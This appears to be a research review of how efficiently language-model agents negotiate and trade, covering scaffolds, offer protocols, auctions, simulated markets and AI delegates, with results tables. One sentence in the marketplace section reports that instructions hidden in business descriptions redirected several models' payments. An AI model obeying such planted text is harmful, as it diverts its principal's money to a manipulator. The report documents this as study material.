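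Zhang and colleagues then gave agents information about the counterpart's type. In one condition, the agent received the best estimate an ideal observer could form from the negotiation so far, along with its uncertainty. In another, it received the true type. They compared both conditions with ordinary play and with a reference strategy computed using the simulator's rules. The table shows how much of the gap between ordinary play and the reference each step closed.

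| Model | Best possible estimate | True type in place of the estimate | Gap still left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

Even when GPT-4o mini knew the counterpart's limit, it could barely use that information. The stronger models used it well, and Claude Opus 4.7 beat the reference strategy, which is possible because the reference relies on a simplified grid of types and prices. Opus 4.7 needed to know the limit for certain. The best estimate helped it very little, so its own poor estimates were probably not what held it back. Zhang and colleagues also report that frontier agents closed only a limited part of the gap in other tests that revealed hidden information, so the stronger models' success here may depend on what an agent learns and how.

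The stronger models also succeeded partly because a known price limit is easy to use. A buyer that knows the seller will accept 60 dollars can offer slightly more than that. A list of ten priorities is harder to use, because the agent still has to find a combination of terms that suits both sides.

### Which step fails?

The evidence that agents fail to infer preferences is fairly strong. The model that read Li and colleagues' transcripts named the partner's top priority correctly about half the time, partly because of projection. It was almost as confident when it was wrong (0.520 on average) as when it was right (0.537), so a negotiator with similar confidence would have little indication that it should ask. In the car sale, supplying the missing priorities closed about a third of the gap to the frontier.

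Better inference also helped in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026). Its method uses the offers so far and signals from the conversation to update an estimate of each party's preferences by Bayes' rule. Negotiations using it reached full agreement more often than those in which a language model inferred the preferences directly. The method assumes that the parties speak sincerely. The rate of full agreement also doesn't measure the joint value of the deals.

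Cosentino and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents know the preferences but do not search for better packages. Agents that knew the other side's preferences still made concessions without getting anything in return and stayed close to the opening price, and most of the gap to the efficient frontier remained. Having both agents write out a proposed trade before each offer did not make the deals more efficient. Inability to calculate can't be the whole explanation, at least in small problems, because pairs in Yao and colleagues' resource game often missed joint results that every model could find alone with full information.

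Agents may also find a good package and fail to secure agreement. In the second car-sale experiment, informed Qwen3 agents failed to agree in 13 percent of negotiations, although almost any contract was better than none. Completed deals had an average joint gain of 1.165, so these failures reduced the average gain by about 0.15 per negotiation. Moving every completed deal to the nearest efficient contract would have added at most 0.07, assuming the reported distance is a straight line. That figure understates the loss from poor terms if the pair's best contract is further away, but failed negotiations clearly accounted for a large part of the lost gain. In the five-party game with a saboteur, hard bargainers also rejected packages that every honest party could have accepted.

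TERMS-Bench supports the first explanation, since the agents' beliefs did not improve. It also shows that a weak model can fail to use information it has. It can't test whether agents search well for packages of terms, because its deals have only one term.

Researchers could begin to separate the explanations using transcripts they already have. For each inefficient deal, they could check whether either agent had proposed a package better for both sides than the final one. If so, the agents found an improvement but did not agree on it. If not, they either lacked the information or did not search well enough.

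New negotiations could separate those two causes by repeating the same scenarios under four conditions:

1. Each agent sees only its own point table.
2. Both agents see both tables, with exact numbers.
3. Software also lists packages that would improve on the current offer for both sides.
4. The agent has the same help but faces a simulated counterpart that accepts any improvement on the current offer.

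The increase in joint value from the first condition to the second would measure the value lost because agents don't know each other's preferences. The increase from the second to the third would measure the loss from poor search, and the increase from the third to the fourth would measure the loss from failing to secure agreement. Failed negotiations would have to count as zero, because agents that know more may also hold out for more and so fail to agree more often.

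## Do scaffolds and negotiation protocols make deals more efficient?

Developers can try to improve an agent's deals without training a better model. They can give it a scaffold, meaning instructions, reasoning steps, memory or tools around the model. They can also restrict the messages that agents exchange, or let conventional software choose the offers. Each option leaves less of the negotiation to the model. The clearest gains in joint value so far come from scaffolds and message rules, mostly for models that negotiated poorly without them. Many of the other reported improvements gave one side a larger share of the same value.

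### Instructions and planning steps

The lightest intervention is to tell an agent how to behave. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition between agents that ran on submitted prompts. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for its emphasis on warmth and on dominance. Warmth was strongly associated with success, while dominance helped agents claim value. In scenarios with room for trades, the researchers recorded the value created separately from each agent's own points, which matters because a dominant agent can earn more from a deal that is worth less in total. But prompts that stress warmth may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they were written, so the association doesn't show that adding warmth to a given prompt would create value.

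Zhu and colleagues tested a more elaborate scaffold in PieArena. Before each message, the model takes two private steps:

1. It updates a record of the negotiation: both sides' offers on every issue, the best package the other side has proposed, the pattern of its concessions, and its likely priorities and limits. It marks each priority or limit as stated or as a hypothesis.
2. It writes a plan for the next message, with a goal, tactics and a candidate package. The instructions tell it to trade away issues that matter little to its own side and a lot to the other.

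Zhu and colleagues call this "shared intentionality", after research on how people collaborate, but the planning step serves only the agent's own principal. In one published example, a recruiter offered a signing bonus of 40,000 dollars, then cut it to 25,000. The candidate noted the change in its record and planned to hold out for 40,000.

Zhu and colleagues measured joint value in a negotiation over a short-term consulting job with six issues: start date, division, city, salary, signing bonus and housing reimbursement. The candidate values a dollar of signing bonus more than a dollar of salary, up to a cap tied to a debt. The two sides also care to different degrees about the division and city, so they can gain by trading. Each of 13 models negotiated 20 times with a copy of itself, with the scaffold on both sides or neither. For comparison, 23 pairs of MBA students negotiated the same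 job at the end of a negotiation course. The students' deals produced an average joint gain of $62,515 over no deal, or 87.4 percent of the maximum.

The table gives the joint-value share without and with the scaffold. The last column counts negotiations without a verified agreement as zero.

| Model | Share in completed deals | Verified deals out of 20 | Share, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
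| GPT-5 | 96.0% → 97.0% | 19 → 19 | 91% → 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% → 94.8% | 20 → 18 | 95% → 85% |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% → 94.1% | 18 → 18 | 85% → 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% → 94.1% | 19 → 18 | 88% → 85% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90.2% → 93.8% | 16 → 15 | 72% → 70% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% → 96.2% | 19 → 15 | 81% → 72% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2% → 93.4% | 18 → 18 | 76% → 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.2% → 86.0% | 19 → 17 | 78% → 73% |
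| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4% → 89.1% | 16 → 16 | 65% → 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% → 89.5% | 18 → 16 | 72% → 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% → 90.3% | 19 → 20 | 76% → 90% |
| o4-mini (high) | 78.0% → 86.0% | 19 → 20 | 74% → 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% → 86.0% | 20 → 12 | 75% → 52% |

Completed deals improved with the scaffold, by a statistically significant 8 to 11 percentage points for six models. The number of models that did significantly better than the students rose from three to five, and the number that did significantly worse fell from six to zero.

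Across all 13 models, the average share in completed deals rose from 86 to 92 percent with the scaffold, but the number of verified deals fell from 240 to 222 out of 260. With failures counted as zero, the average share was 79 percent without the scaffold and 78 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost far more from failed negotiations than it gained from better terms.

This calculation probably understates the scaffold's benefit. An agreement counts as verified only if the agents' final forms are valid and consistent, so some failures may be clerical errors that a person could fix. Zhu and colleagues had also screened models for the ability to complete this scenario without the scaffold, which may have inflated the unscaffolded figures. In a larger set of negotiations between different models, over another job offer and a licensing contract, the deal rate fell only from 91.8 to 89.9 percent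 with the scaffold. Still, there is no clear evidence that the scaffold generally improves a principal's results when failed negotiations are counted along with completed deals.

Extra steps can also cause errors. In the negotiations between different models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on payoff calculations fell from 80 to 57 percent with the scaffold, and GPT-4.1 more often accepted deals worse than its outside option. In LLM-Deliberation, GPT-4 did better with some of the reasoning steps than with all of them.

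The improvement in terms contrasts with the car-sale experiment of Cosentino and colleagues, in which writing out a trade before each offer did not make deals more efficient. This may be because PieArena's agents received detailed scoring rules, whereas the car-sale prompts only sorted terms into critical, important and flexible. An agent with exact payoffs can check whether a trade is worth making. Zhu and colleagues switched the record and the plan on together, so their comparison can't show which of the two helped.

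The other comparisons with students concern how the two sides divided the value. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the available gain when it bargained with students over the price of a property. In a seven-issue job negotiation, students took 53.8 percent against GPT-5 with the scaffold, which was not significantly different from GPT-5's share. The students had received coaching on multi-issue negotiation immediately before that task.

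### Feedback about the buyer's result

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, gave buyers' agents a formula for judging how well they are doing. The MERIT score is

1.01 × *CS* + 0.88 × *NP* + 1.10 × *AR*.

Consumer surplus (*CS*) is the buyer's price limit minus the agreed price, divided by the limit minus the seller's cost. Negotiation power (*NP*) is the seller's opening price minus the agreed price, divided by the opening price minus the cost. The acquisition ratio (*AR*) measures how similar the purchased product is to the one the buyer wanted, based on a language model's numerical representations of the two.

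The weights come from a survey in which 180 people chose the better of two negotiation transcripts. The score predicted their choices better than profit alone did. The area under the ROC curve was 0.80 for the score and 0.68 for profit alone, where 0.5 is chance.

A deal can score higher without being more efficient. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 500 dollars for a camera that costs the seller 400, and the seller opens at 550. A deal at 450 dollars has a *CS* of 0.50 and an *NP* of 0.67. If the camera is exactly what the buyer wanted, that deal scores 2.20 and a deal at 420 dollars scores 2.68. The joint value is 100 dollars in both cases, so the second deal scores higher only because the buyer gets 30 dollars more and the seller gets 30 dollars less.

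AgoraBench, the accompanying benchmark, has nine markets. They include a basic sale and variants in which the parties may deceive each other, the seller has a monopoly, the buyer can pay in instalments or the seller has a bad reputation. Some markets offer one product and others several. With one product, the agents mostly bargain over price, so joint value depends mainly on the deal rate. With several, they can also lose joint value by choosing the wrong product, but MERIT measures how closely the product matches the buyer's wish, not whether it creates the most joint value.

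In the prompting method, the buyer's agent estimates the seller's hidden cost from its offers and then calculates *CS* and *NP* for possible prices. Oh and colleagues compared it with ReAct, a standard method in which the model reasons before it acts.

| Buyers' agents | Products | ReAct: score / deal rate | Feedback: score / deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models | several | 1.36 / 90.3% | 1.58 / 99.6% |
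| Six newer models | one | 1.58 / 96.4% | 1.75 / 96.6% |
| Six newer models | several | 1.54 / 92.0% | 1.79 / 96.1% |
| GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning switched on | several | 1.84 / 99.6% | 2.04 / 99.6% |

With feedback, the older models closed many deals they had previously missed. Gemini 1.5 Flash's deal rate with one product rose from 63.2 to 99.8 percent, which benefits both sides if those sales were worthwhile. Among the newer models, the score with one product rose by about 10 percent, while the deal rate barely changed. With several products, the score rose by about 16 percent and the deal rate by an average of 4.1 percentage points. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounted for 3.6 of those points. For the stronger models, feedback mainly got the buyer a better price or a closer match to the product it wanted.

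A wasteful method can still give the buyer a higher score. With one product, Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.00 as the buyer with feedback and 2.12 when a fixed schedule set its prices, starting at half its budget and rising steadily. Only 76.7 percent of negotiations under the schedule ended in a deal, so almost a quarter of possible sales failed.

Oh and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b to imitate the buyer's reasoning, messages and actions in transcripts that people had preferred. They left the seller's private thoughts out of the training data because a real buyer couldn't see them. With several products, the deal rate rose from 65.3 to 93.1 percent, compared with 86.6 percent for the feedback prompt. With one product, it hardly changed, from 89.3 to 89.6 percent. The training examples all came from one type of multi-product market. The tests covered all nine markets and included a seller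 model absent from the training data, so the model had learned more than how to handle one opponent.

### Rules for offers and bids

A protocol specifies which messages agents may send, in what order, and what ends the negotiation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tests whether such rules help two agents divide two goods that they value differently. It compares three conditions:

- Free conversation, with a cap on the number of messages.
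- A fixed format, in which every offer states a share of each good, and acceptances and rejections are separate message types.
- The same format with software that checks each message before delivery. It returns messages that break a rule. If an offer is worse for its sender than the previous one, it forwards the offer with a warning.

The agents reveal only their offers, and their instructions forbid them to say how much they value the goods. The protocol therefore doesn't rely on truthful reports of these values, but it also can't calculate the best division of the goods.

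The trials used two small, openly available models, with 30 negotiations in each condition.

| Model | Condition | Agreements | Joint-value share in agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free conversation | 90.0% | 75.3% |
| | fixed format | 100% | 75.8% |
| | format with checks | 100% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| | fixed format | 100% | 83.5% |
| | format with checks | 100% | 82.8% |

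In free conversation, both models did little better than an even split, which gives 75 percent in the basic version of the task. With the fixed format, Llama 4 Scout closed about a third of the remaining gap, an improvement of more than three standard errors. Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly, possibly by chance. Checking messages made results less variable but did not clearly raise either model's average.

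Part of the rise in agreements came from better record-keeping. A researcher read the three Llama 3.1 8B conversations recorded as failures and found that two contained agreements the software had missed because the wording did not fit its pattern. The true agreement rate was therefore about 97 percent. A fixed format helps prevent this kind of error, but the agents had reached those two deals without it.

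An auction takes more of the decision away from the agents. In the same paper, three agents value an item at, for example, 40, 65 and 90 points, and each sends the auctioneer a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so its best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it, whatever the others do.

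Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B's was 90 in only one auction and ranged from 75 to 100 in the others. Both models produced the efficient result every time, because even a bid of 75 beats a rival's bid of 65. If the second bidder had valued the item at 80 and bid that amount, a bid of 75 would have lost and the item would have gone to the wrong agent. Efficiency thus depends on bids being close enough to the bidders' values to rank the bidders correctly, which is easier when those values are far apart.

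This solution doesn't transfer easily to a buyer and a seller who both have private limits. If the buyer values an item at $100 and the seller values it at $60, the buyer would pay $60 and the seller would receive $100 under the corresponding payment rule, so someone else must supply the other $40. This need for a subsidy is the problem behind the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem.

A rigid format can also hinder agreement. In a third task, three agents had to agree on exactly the same division of five jobs within six rounds. They succeeded in one of 24 attempts, with a joint-value share of 52.2 percent. All the agents had the same strict format instructions, so the result doesn't show how they would have done in free conversation.

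An earlier approach, from 2024, changed how the agent calculates but not the messages. The workflow in *Game-theoretic LLM*, by Hua and colleagues, as described in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, guides a model through computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Hua and colleagues reported that models played much more rationally with this guidance. The calculation requires both sides' payoffs, so an agent has to know or estimate what its counterpart wants. Rational play also doesn't guarantee an efficient deal, because two parties can each make the best response to the other and still both be worse off than under another agreement, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

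### Letting conventional software negotiate

The most radical option is to replace the language model with a conventional negotiating program. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament between nine such programs in a simulated freight market. Each shipper negotiates the price of transport separately with every carrier, with up to six turns per side. A matching procedure then selects from the agreed deals, given that shippers prefer lower prices and carriers prefer higher ones.

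A matched carrier scores the agreed price minus a reference price for the route. A matched shipper scores the sale price of its goods minus their cost and the price of transport. Unmatched agents score zero. As in AgenticPay, the price cancels out of the sum of the two scores:

joint value = sale price − cost of goods − reference price.

de Avila-Armenta and colleagues did not report this sum, but the formula shows that a program can't raise the joint value of a match by bargaining well. The market gains only if more worthwhile shipments find a carrier, or if scarce carriers go to the shipments that create the most value.

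In the balanced market, with nine agents on each side, the four best programs on the carrier side were statistically tied. One was trained to imitate another program's offers, and one was trained by reinforcement learning. The other two calculated which offer had the highest expected value, given an estimate of what the shipper would accept. A program that searched through possible offers came fifth, and two programs with fixed concession rules came last. On the shipper side, however, one of the rule-based programs came second, and eight of the nine programs were close together.

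How well a principal did often had little to do with joint value. The lowest-scoring carrier program found a match in 93 percent of negotiations, but its prices averaged 46 dollars below the reference, with unmatched negotiations counted as zero. The top-scoring program matched in only 79 percent but earned 98 dollars on average. When shippers were scarce, the reinforcement-learned carrier's match rate fell to 16 percent, but shippers still found a carrier in about 86 percent of negotiations, compared with 82 percent in the balanced market, because rival carriers took the business.

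The language models did poorly. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested nine models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in smaller markets where each model had three of the conventional programs on its own side. Against the two strongest programs, the models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to beating them, with the highest average profit of any shipper, but its lead could be chance.

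Most of these losses reduce the principal's share. As a carrier, Llama 3.1 8B found a match every time but averaged 113 dollars below the reference price, so its weak bargaining transferred money from its principal to the shippers. Llama 3.2 1B found a match in only 38 percent of negotiations as a carrier. Because there were four agents on each side, each failure also left a shipper without a carrier, and the pair lost whatever the shipment would have been worth.

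The comparison has limited relevance for current agents. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, each had a single fixed prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 70B almost never matched because it exceeded a 90-second time limit on the researchers' computer. The researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation, and disclose this as a potential competing interest.

Since price was the only issue, the tournament also can't show whether conventional software finds better trades between issues. Such software could have a large advantage, because a program that knows both point tables can check thousands of packages almost instantly. But it would have difficulty learning the other side's preferences, particularly from ordinary conversation. A language model could estimate those preferences while software searches for packages that suit both sides, but the freight experiment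 didn't include this combination.

### Which gains persist in stronger models?

In PieArena, the scaffold helped weaker negotiators more. Eight models started below 90 percent of the maximum joint value without it. The scaffold improved their completed deals by 8.7 percentage points on average, closing 45 percent of the gap to the maximum. The five models that started above 90 percent improved by 1.1 points on average, closing 17 percent of a much smaller gap, and none of these five models' individual gains was statistically significant.

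"Stronger" here means better at this task. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the most capable models available when Zhu and colleagues ran their tests, but without the scaffold it consistently settled for deals worth about 80 percent of the maximum. With the scaffold, all 20 of its negotiations succeeded and its deals averaged 90 percent of the maximum. A capable model can therefore habitually settle too early, and a prompt can correct this.

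GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were already within five points of the maximum, so their lack of improvement is weak evidence about harder negotiations. In AgenticPay, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's agreements achieved only 67 percent of the possible joint value, so a scaffold would have far more room to help there. These experiments also did not test the fixed offer format on strong models. The better of the two small models gained more from it, so its benefit may not shrink with ability as the scaffold's did.

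## What happens to efficiency in groups and markets?

When more than two parties can trade, an agent has to choose a partner as well as terms, which is partly why scores in AgenticPay fell in larger markets. Two agents can sign the best contract available to them and still reduce the group's total value, because neither can then deal with anyone else.

In an invented example, buyers A and B each need one supplier, and suppliers S and T can each take one job. The table gives the joint value, in dollars, of the best contract for each buyer-supplier pair.

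| | Supplier S | Supplier T |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 100 | 90 |
| Buyer B | 80 | 20 |

A and S create more value together than any other pair, but if A hires S, B can only hire T, and the two contracts create 120 dollars in total. If A hires T and B hires S, the total is 170 dollars. Judged pair by pair, every contract has a joint-value share of 100 percent, yet the first allocation achieves only 71 percent of the value the group could have created.

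Competition can correct this if payments are flexible. Suppose A and S split their 100 dollars evenly, and B and T split their 20. B could offer S a gain of 60 dollars and keep 20, which would leave both better off, and A would then turn to T. This works only if S considers new offers after receiving an acceptable one.

If every pair must split its gains evenly, no such offer is possible. A and S each get 50 dollars together and less with anyone else, so they stay together and the group loses 50 dollars. Economists call this allocation stable because no two parties would both gain by leaving their partners for each other. Conflicts between stability and efficiency are a central subject of matching theory. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines whether standard matching procedures work as intended when language-model agents choose on people's behalf.

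### Too few trades, or the wrong traders

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, measured the efficiency of a whole market. They used a double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices for the same good, and followed a design that the economist Vernon Smith had tested on people in 1962. Eleven buyers had price limits from $0.75 to $3.25, in 25-cent steps, and 11 sellers had the same range. Each agent knew only its own limit and could trade one unit per round. Software gave the agents up to 300 turns per round, in random order, and a trade closed as soon as a bid met the best asking price or an asking price met the best bid.

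The joint value is highest, at $7.50 per round, when the five buyers with the highest limits trade with the five sellers with the lowest. A sixth trade, between a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of $2.00, adds nothing. A trade that benefits both sides can still lower the joint value. If a buyer with a limit of $1.75 takes the place of one with a limit of $2.25, it falls by 50 cents.

The table averages results over five rounds, with ten runs per model. The last column gives the highest share that the same average number of trades could have achieved.

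| Model | Trades per round | Joint-value share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.8 | 87% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4.3 | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.4 mini made enough trades, so most of its loss must have come from the wrong agents trading. GPT-5.4 lost value both because it made too few trades and because the wrong agents traded. Its agents often improved on the standing offer by only one cent, which may never close the gap between buyers and sellers, since 22 agents share 300 turns and each gets about 14 if nobody trades. The weaker model did best, although Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

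The researchers conclude that human markets are more efficient, but they compared the models with Smith's participants only on prices and the number of trades, not on joint value. By the fifth round, the typical deviation from the theoretical price was 3.5 percent for people and between 11.7 and 28.1 percent for the models. Variable prices can be a sign that the wrong agents are trading, but they do not show how much value the market loses.

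### A marketplace with search and messages

Consumers' agents usually have to find a business before negotiating with it. Microsoft researchers simulated this process in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). A consumer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges text messages with their agents, receives order proposals and pays for the one it accepts. The larger simulations have 100 consumers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each consumer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as parking or live music, which the agent may have to ask about.

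A consumer's utility from an order is

*V* × *F* − *P*.

*V* is the value of having the need met, which the experimenters set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

This sum leaves out what the businesses earn, so it is not joint value. Suppose a meal costs 10 dollars on average, so *V* is 20. The consumer gains 12 dollars from a suitable restaurant that charges 8, and 8 dollars from one that charges 12. If the two restaurants have the same costs, the 4-dollar difference is only a transfer between the consumer and the business. But if the agent orders from an 8-dollar restaurant that lacks a required feature, the consumer loses 8 dollars and the 20 dollars of value is never created.

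With perfect search, where the agent receives the three businesses that best match the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum consumer welfare. They also beat a baseline that picks at random among businesses that meet every requirement, so they must have found better prices as well as suitable businesses.

With realistic search, the agent writes its own queries and gets pages of ten results, matched on menu items. The proprietary models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right items and ignoring other features, which suggests that asking businesses about their features helped. But they did not generally beat choosing at random among fully suitable businesses. High prices alone are unlikely to explain this, since the random choice also ignores price, so some agents probably bought unsuitable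 orders or nothing. The openly available gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B were competitive when search was perfect but did notably worse when it was realistic. Qwen3-14B did badly with both kinds of search, sometimes stopping before it had paid and sometimes buying far too much.

In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better outcomes.

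Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists do harm partly because agents tend to accept the first proposal they receive. Depending on the model and market, agents chose the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 was the least affected, choosing the first in 60 percent of contractor tasks and the third in 13.3 percent.

A consumer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these rates do not measure lost value. Taking the first offer does harm when a better one has yet to arrive, and a longer list makes it more likely that an unsuitable business will reply first. It also prevents the correction in the example with two buyers and two suppliers, where S has to wait for B's offer. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait to compare more offers before choosing.

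Instructions hidden in a business's description often led GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B to send all their payments to that business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. A redirected payment reduces joint value only if the manipulative business serves the consumer less well or has higher costs than the one it displaces.

### Bad prices and lost value

The distinction between transfers and losses also matters for interpreting *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compiled a list of 100 real vehicles, electronic devices and properties, and had a buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargain over the price of 50 of them, for up to 30 rounds per item. Both agents know the retail price, but only the seller's agent knows the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o estimated. The buyer's agent has one of five budgets, from 20 percent above the retail price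 to 20 percent below the wholesale cost, and is instructed not to exceed it.

Some of the nine models exceeded their budgets or sold below cost. Qwen2.5-7B did so at rates of 11.8 and 7.9 percent, respectively, and GPT-4.1 at rates of 2.2 and 0.7 percent. Several models also paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it, often after telling the seller how much they could spend.

An invented product with a wholesale cost of 100 dollars and a retail price of 150 shows which of these failures lose joint value.

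| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who values it at 160 pays 120 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Same buyer pays 155, above retail | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Same buyer pays 90, below cost | 70 | −10 | 60 |
| Same buyer and seller fail to agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer who values it at 80 pays 90 | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe their game as zero-sum, which is correct once a sale is certain but ignores whether the sale should happen. They also give the buyer a budget but no valuation, and a buyer can value a car at more than their budget. Their results therefore can't show how much joint value the agents lost.

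If the budget is also the most that the product is worth to the buyer, real losses occur at the lowest budget, where every sale destroys value equal to 20 percent of the wholesale cost. Sales below cost were most common at this level, reaching almost 18.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Negotiations that ran to the last round without a decision were also most common among weak buyers with low budgets. When no worthwhile sale exists, such a deadlock wastes only time and computation.

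Pairing a weak agent with a strong one only transferred money from the weak agent to the strong one. In 39 sales that every pairing completed, weaker buyers paid DeepSeek-R1 1.1 to 2.1 percent more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did. Weaker sellers received 6.9 to 14.1 percent less from DeepSeek-R1 than a DeepSeek-R1 seller did.

### Trading chips in groups of three

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, measured the joint value of a group. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private, random value between 10 cents and a dollar per chip. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each makes three offers. The other two decide at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, software picks one at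 random, so the chips may go to the player who gains less from them.

The benchmark is the redistribution of chips that has the highest total value while leaving no player worse off than at the start. Qian and colleagues compute it from every player's true values using linear programming, a method for maximising a sum under constraints. It is Pareto-efficient and sets an upper bound that players with private information are unlikely to reach.

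An early trade can block a better outcome. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ana, 40 to Ben and 90 to Cleo. Cleo buys Ana's ten blue chips with all ten of her green ones, which raises the joint value by 7 dollars but leaves her with no green chips to buy from Ben. If she had paid Ana only five, she could have used the other five to buy six of Ben's blue chips and raised the joint value by another 3 dollars. Green chips work like money, but they can run out, so the price of one trade affects what the group can achieve later.

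Qian and colleagues had 216 people play 144 games and then gave language models the same starting positions. They also wrote a program that infers the other players' possible values from the trades they have accepted and rejected, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

| Players | Share of the maximum joint gain |
|---|---|
| Purpose-built program | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
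| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The ranges cover games with two, three and four colours. The program made selfish offers that the other players often rejected, yet its groups created the most value. Selfish bargaining therefore does not necessarily reduce joint value, at least when the bargainer can work out which trades are worthwhile. The program was designed for this game, which gave it an advantage, and the two language models date from 2024.

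GPT-4o and the people did about equally well, but in different ways. People tended to offer trades of equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o made generous offers, sometimes five chips for one, which other copies of it readily accepted. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o's early trades often left it without the chips for a better trade later. In one example game, a player gained $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones and then couldn't accept an offer of ten for ten, which would have been worth $2.00.

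### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, let people use an AI system in the same chip game. The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An adviser suggested a move before the player acted, a coach commented on the player's plan, and a delegate acted without asking for approval. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help, and the others couldn't see whether they had.

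Groups without AI achieved 0.537 of the maximum joint gain in the earlier experiment, and groups of only AI agents achieved 0.595 in simulation. The table shows the effect of making each kind of help available and the average joint gain from accepted trades.

| Help available | Effect on group's share | p-value (corrected for three comparisons) | Gain per AI-assisted trade | Gain per manual trade |
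|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 0.89 (1.00) | $3.20 | $2.68 |
| Coach | +0.026 | 0.51 (1.00) | $2.90 | $2.75 |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.03 (0.10) | $3.29 | $3.11 |

Only the delegate came close to a clear benefit, and its estimated effect of 0.084 is surprisingly large. In the simulation, replacing all three people with agents raised the group's share by 0.058. Players used the delegate for just under half of their offers, so one would expect a smaller gain, perhaps 0.03. Some of the estimated effect may be due to chance or to differences between the new participants and the earlier ones, who were not part of the same random assignment.

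Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only 30.5 percent changed their offers after hearing from the coach. But the filter does not explain the difference between the adviser and the delegate well. Groups completed 158 AI-assisted trades with the adviser and 160 with the delegate, and the trades were of similar value. Most of the difference came from trades that people proposed without help.

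The delegate may have helped people who didn't use it. In delegate games, players who made all their own offers earned an average of 0.218 of the group's maximum, compared with 0.201 for players who used the delegate and 0.179 for players in the groups without AI. This counts against the worry that people who use a delegate gain at the expense of those who don't.

However, the increase of 0.039 for non-users was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.16), and better bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves. Non-users in adviser games did no better than the earlier players, although those games had just as many good AI-assisted trades. If such trades were enough to help everyone else, non-users in adviser games should have benefited too.

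Whatever effect the delegate had, only 19 percent of participants said they would choose it for another game, while 44 percent chose the adviser, often because they wanted to stay in control.

### Rules that make agents keep their promises

Agents in a market also lose joint value when they avoid worthwhile trades for fear of being cheated. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a barter market with 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents and three goods. Each agent can produce one of the goods, losing 1 point for each unit it makes, and gains 3 points for each unit it consumes of the other two. So a unit that reaches an agent who can use it creates 2 points of joint value. But an agent can take its partner's goods without delivering its own.

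The agents could always talk, and Ng and Shen added one formal rule at a time. After round 50, they introduced saboteurs that always cheated. The totals are the average points an honest agent earned.

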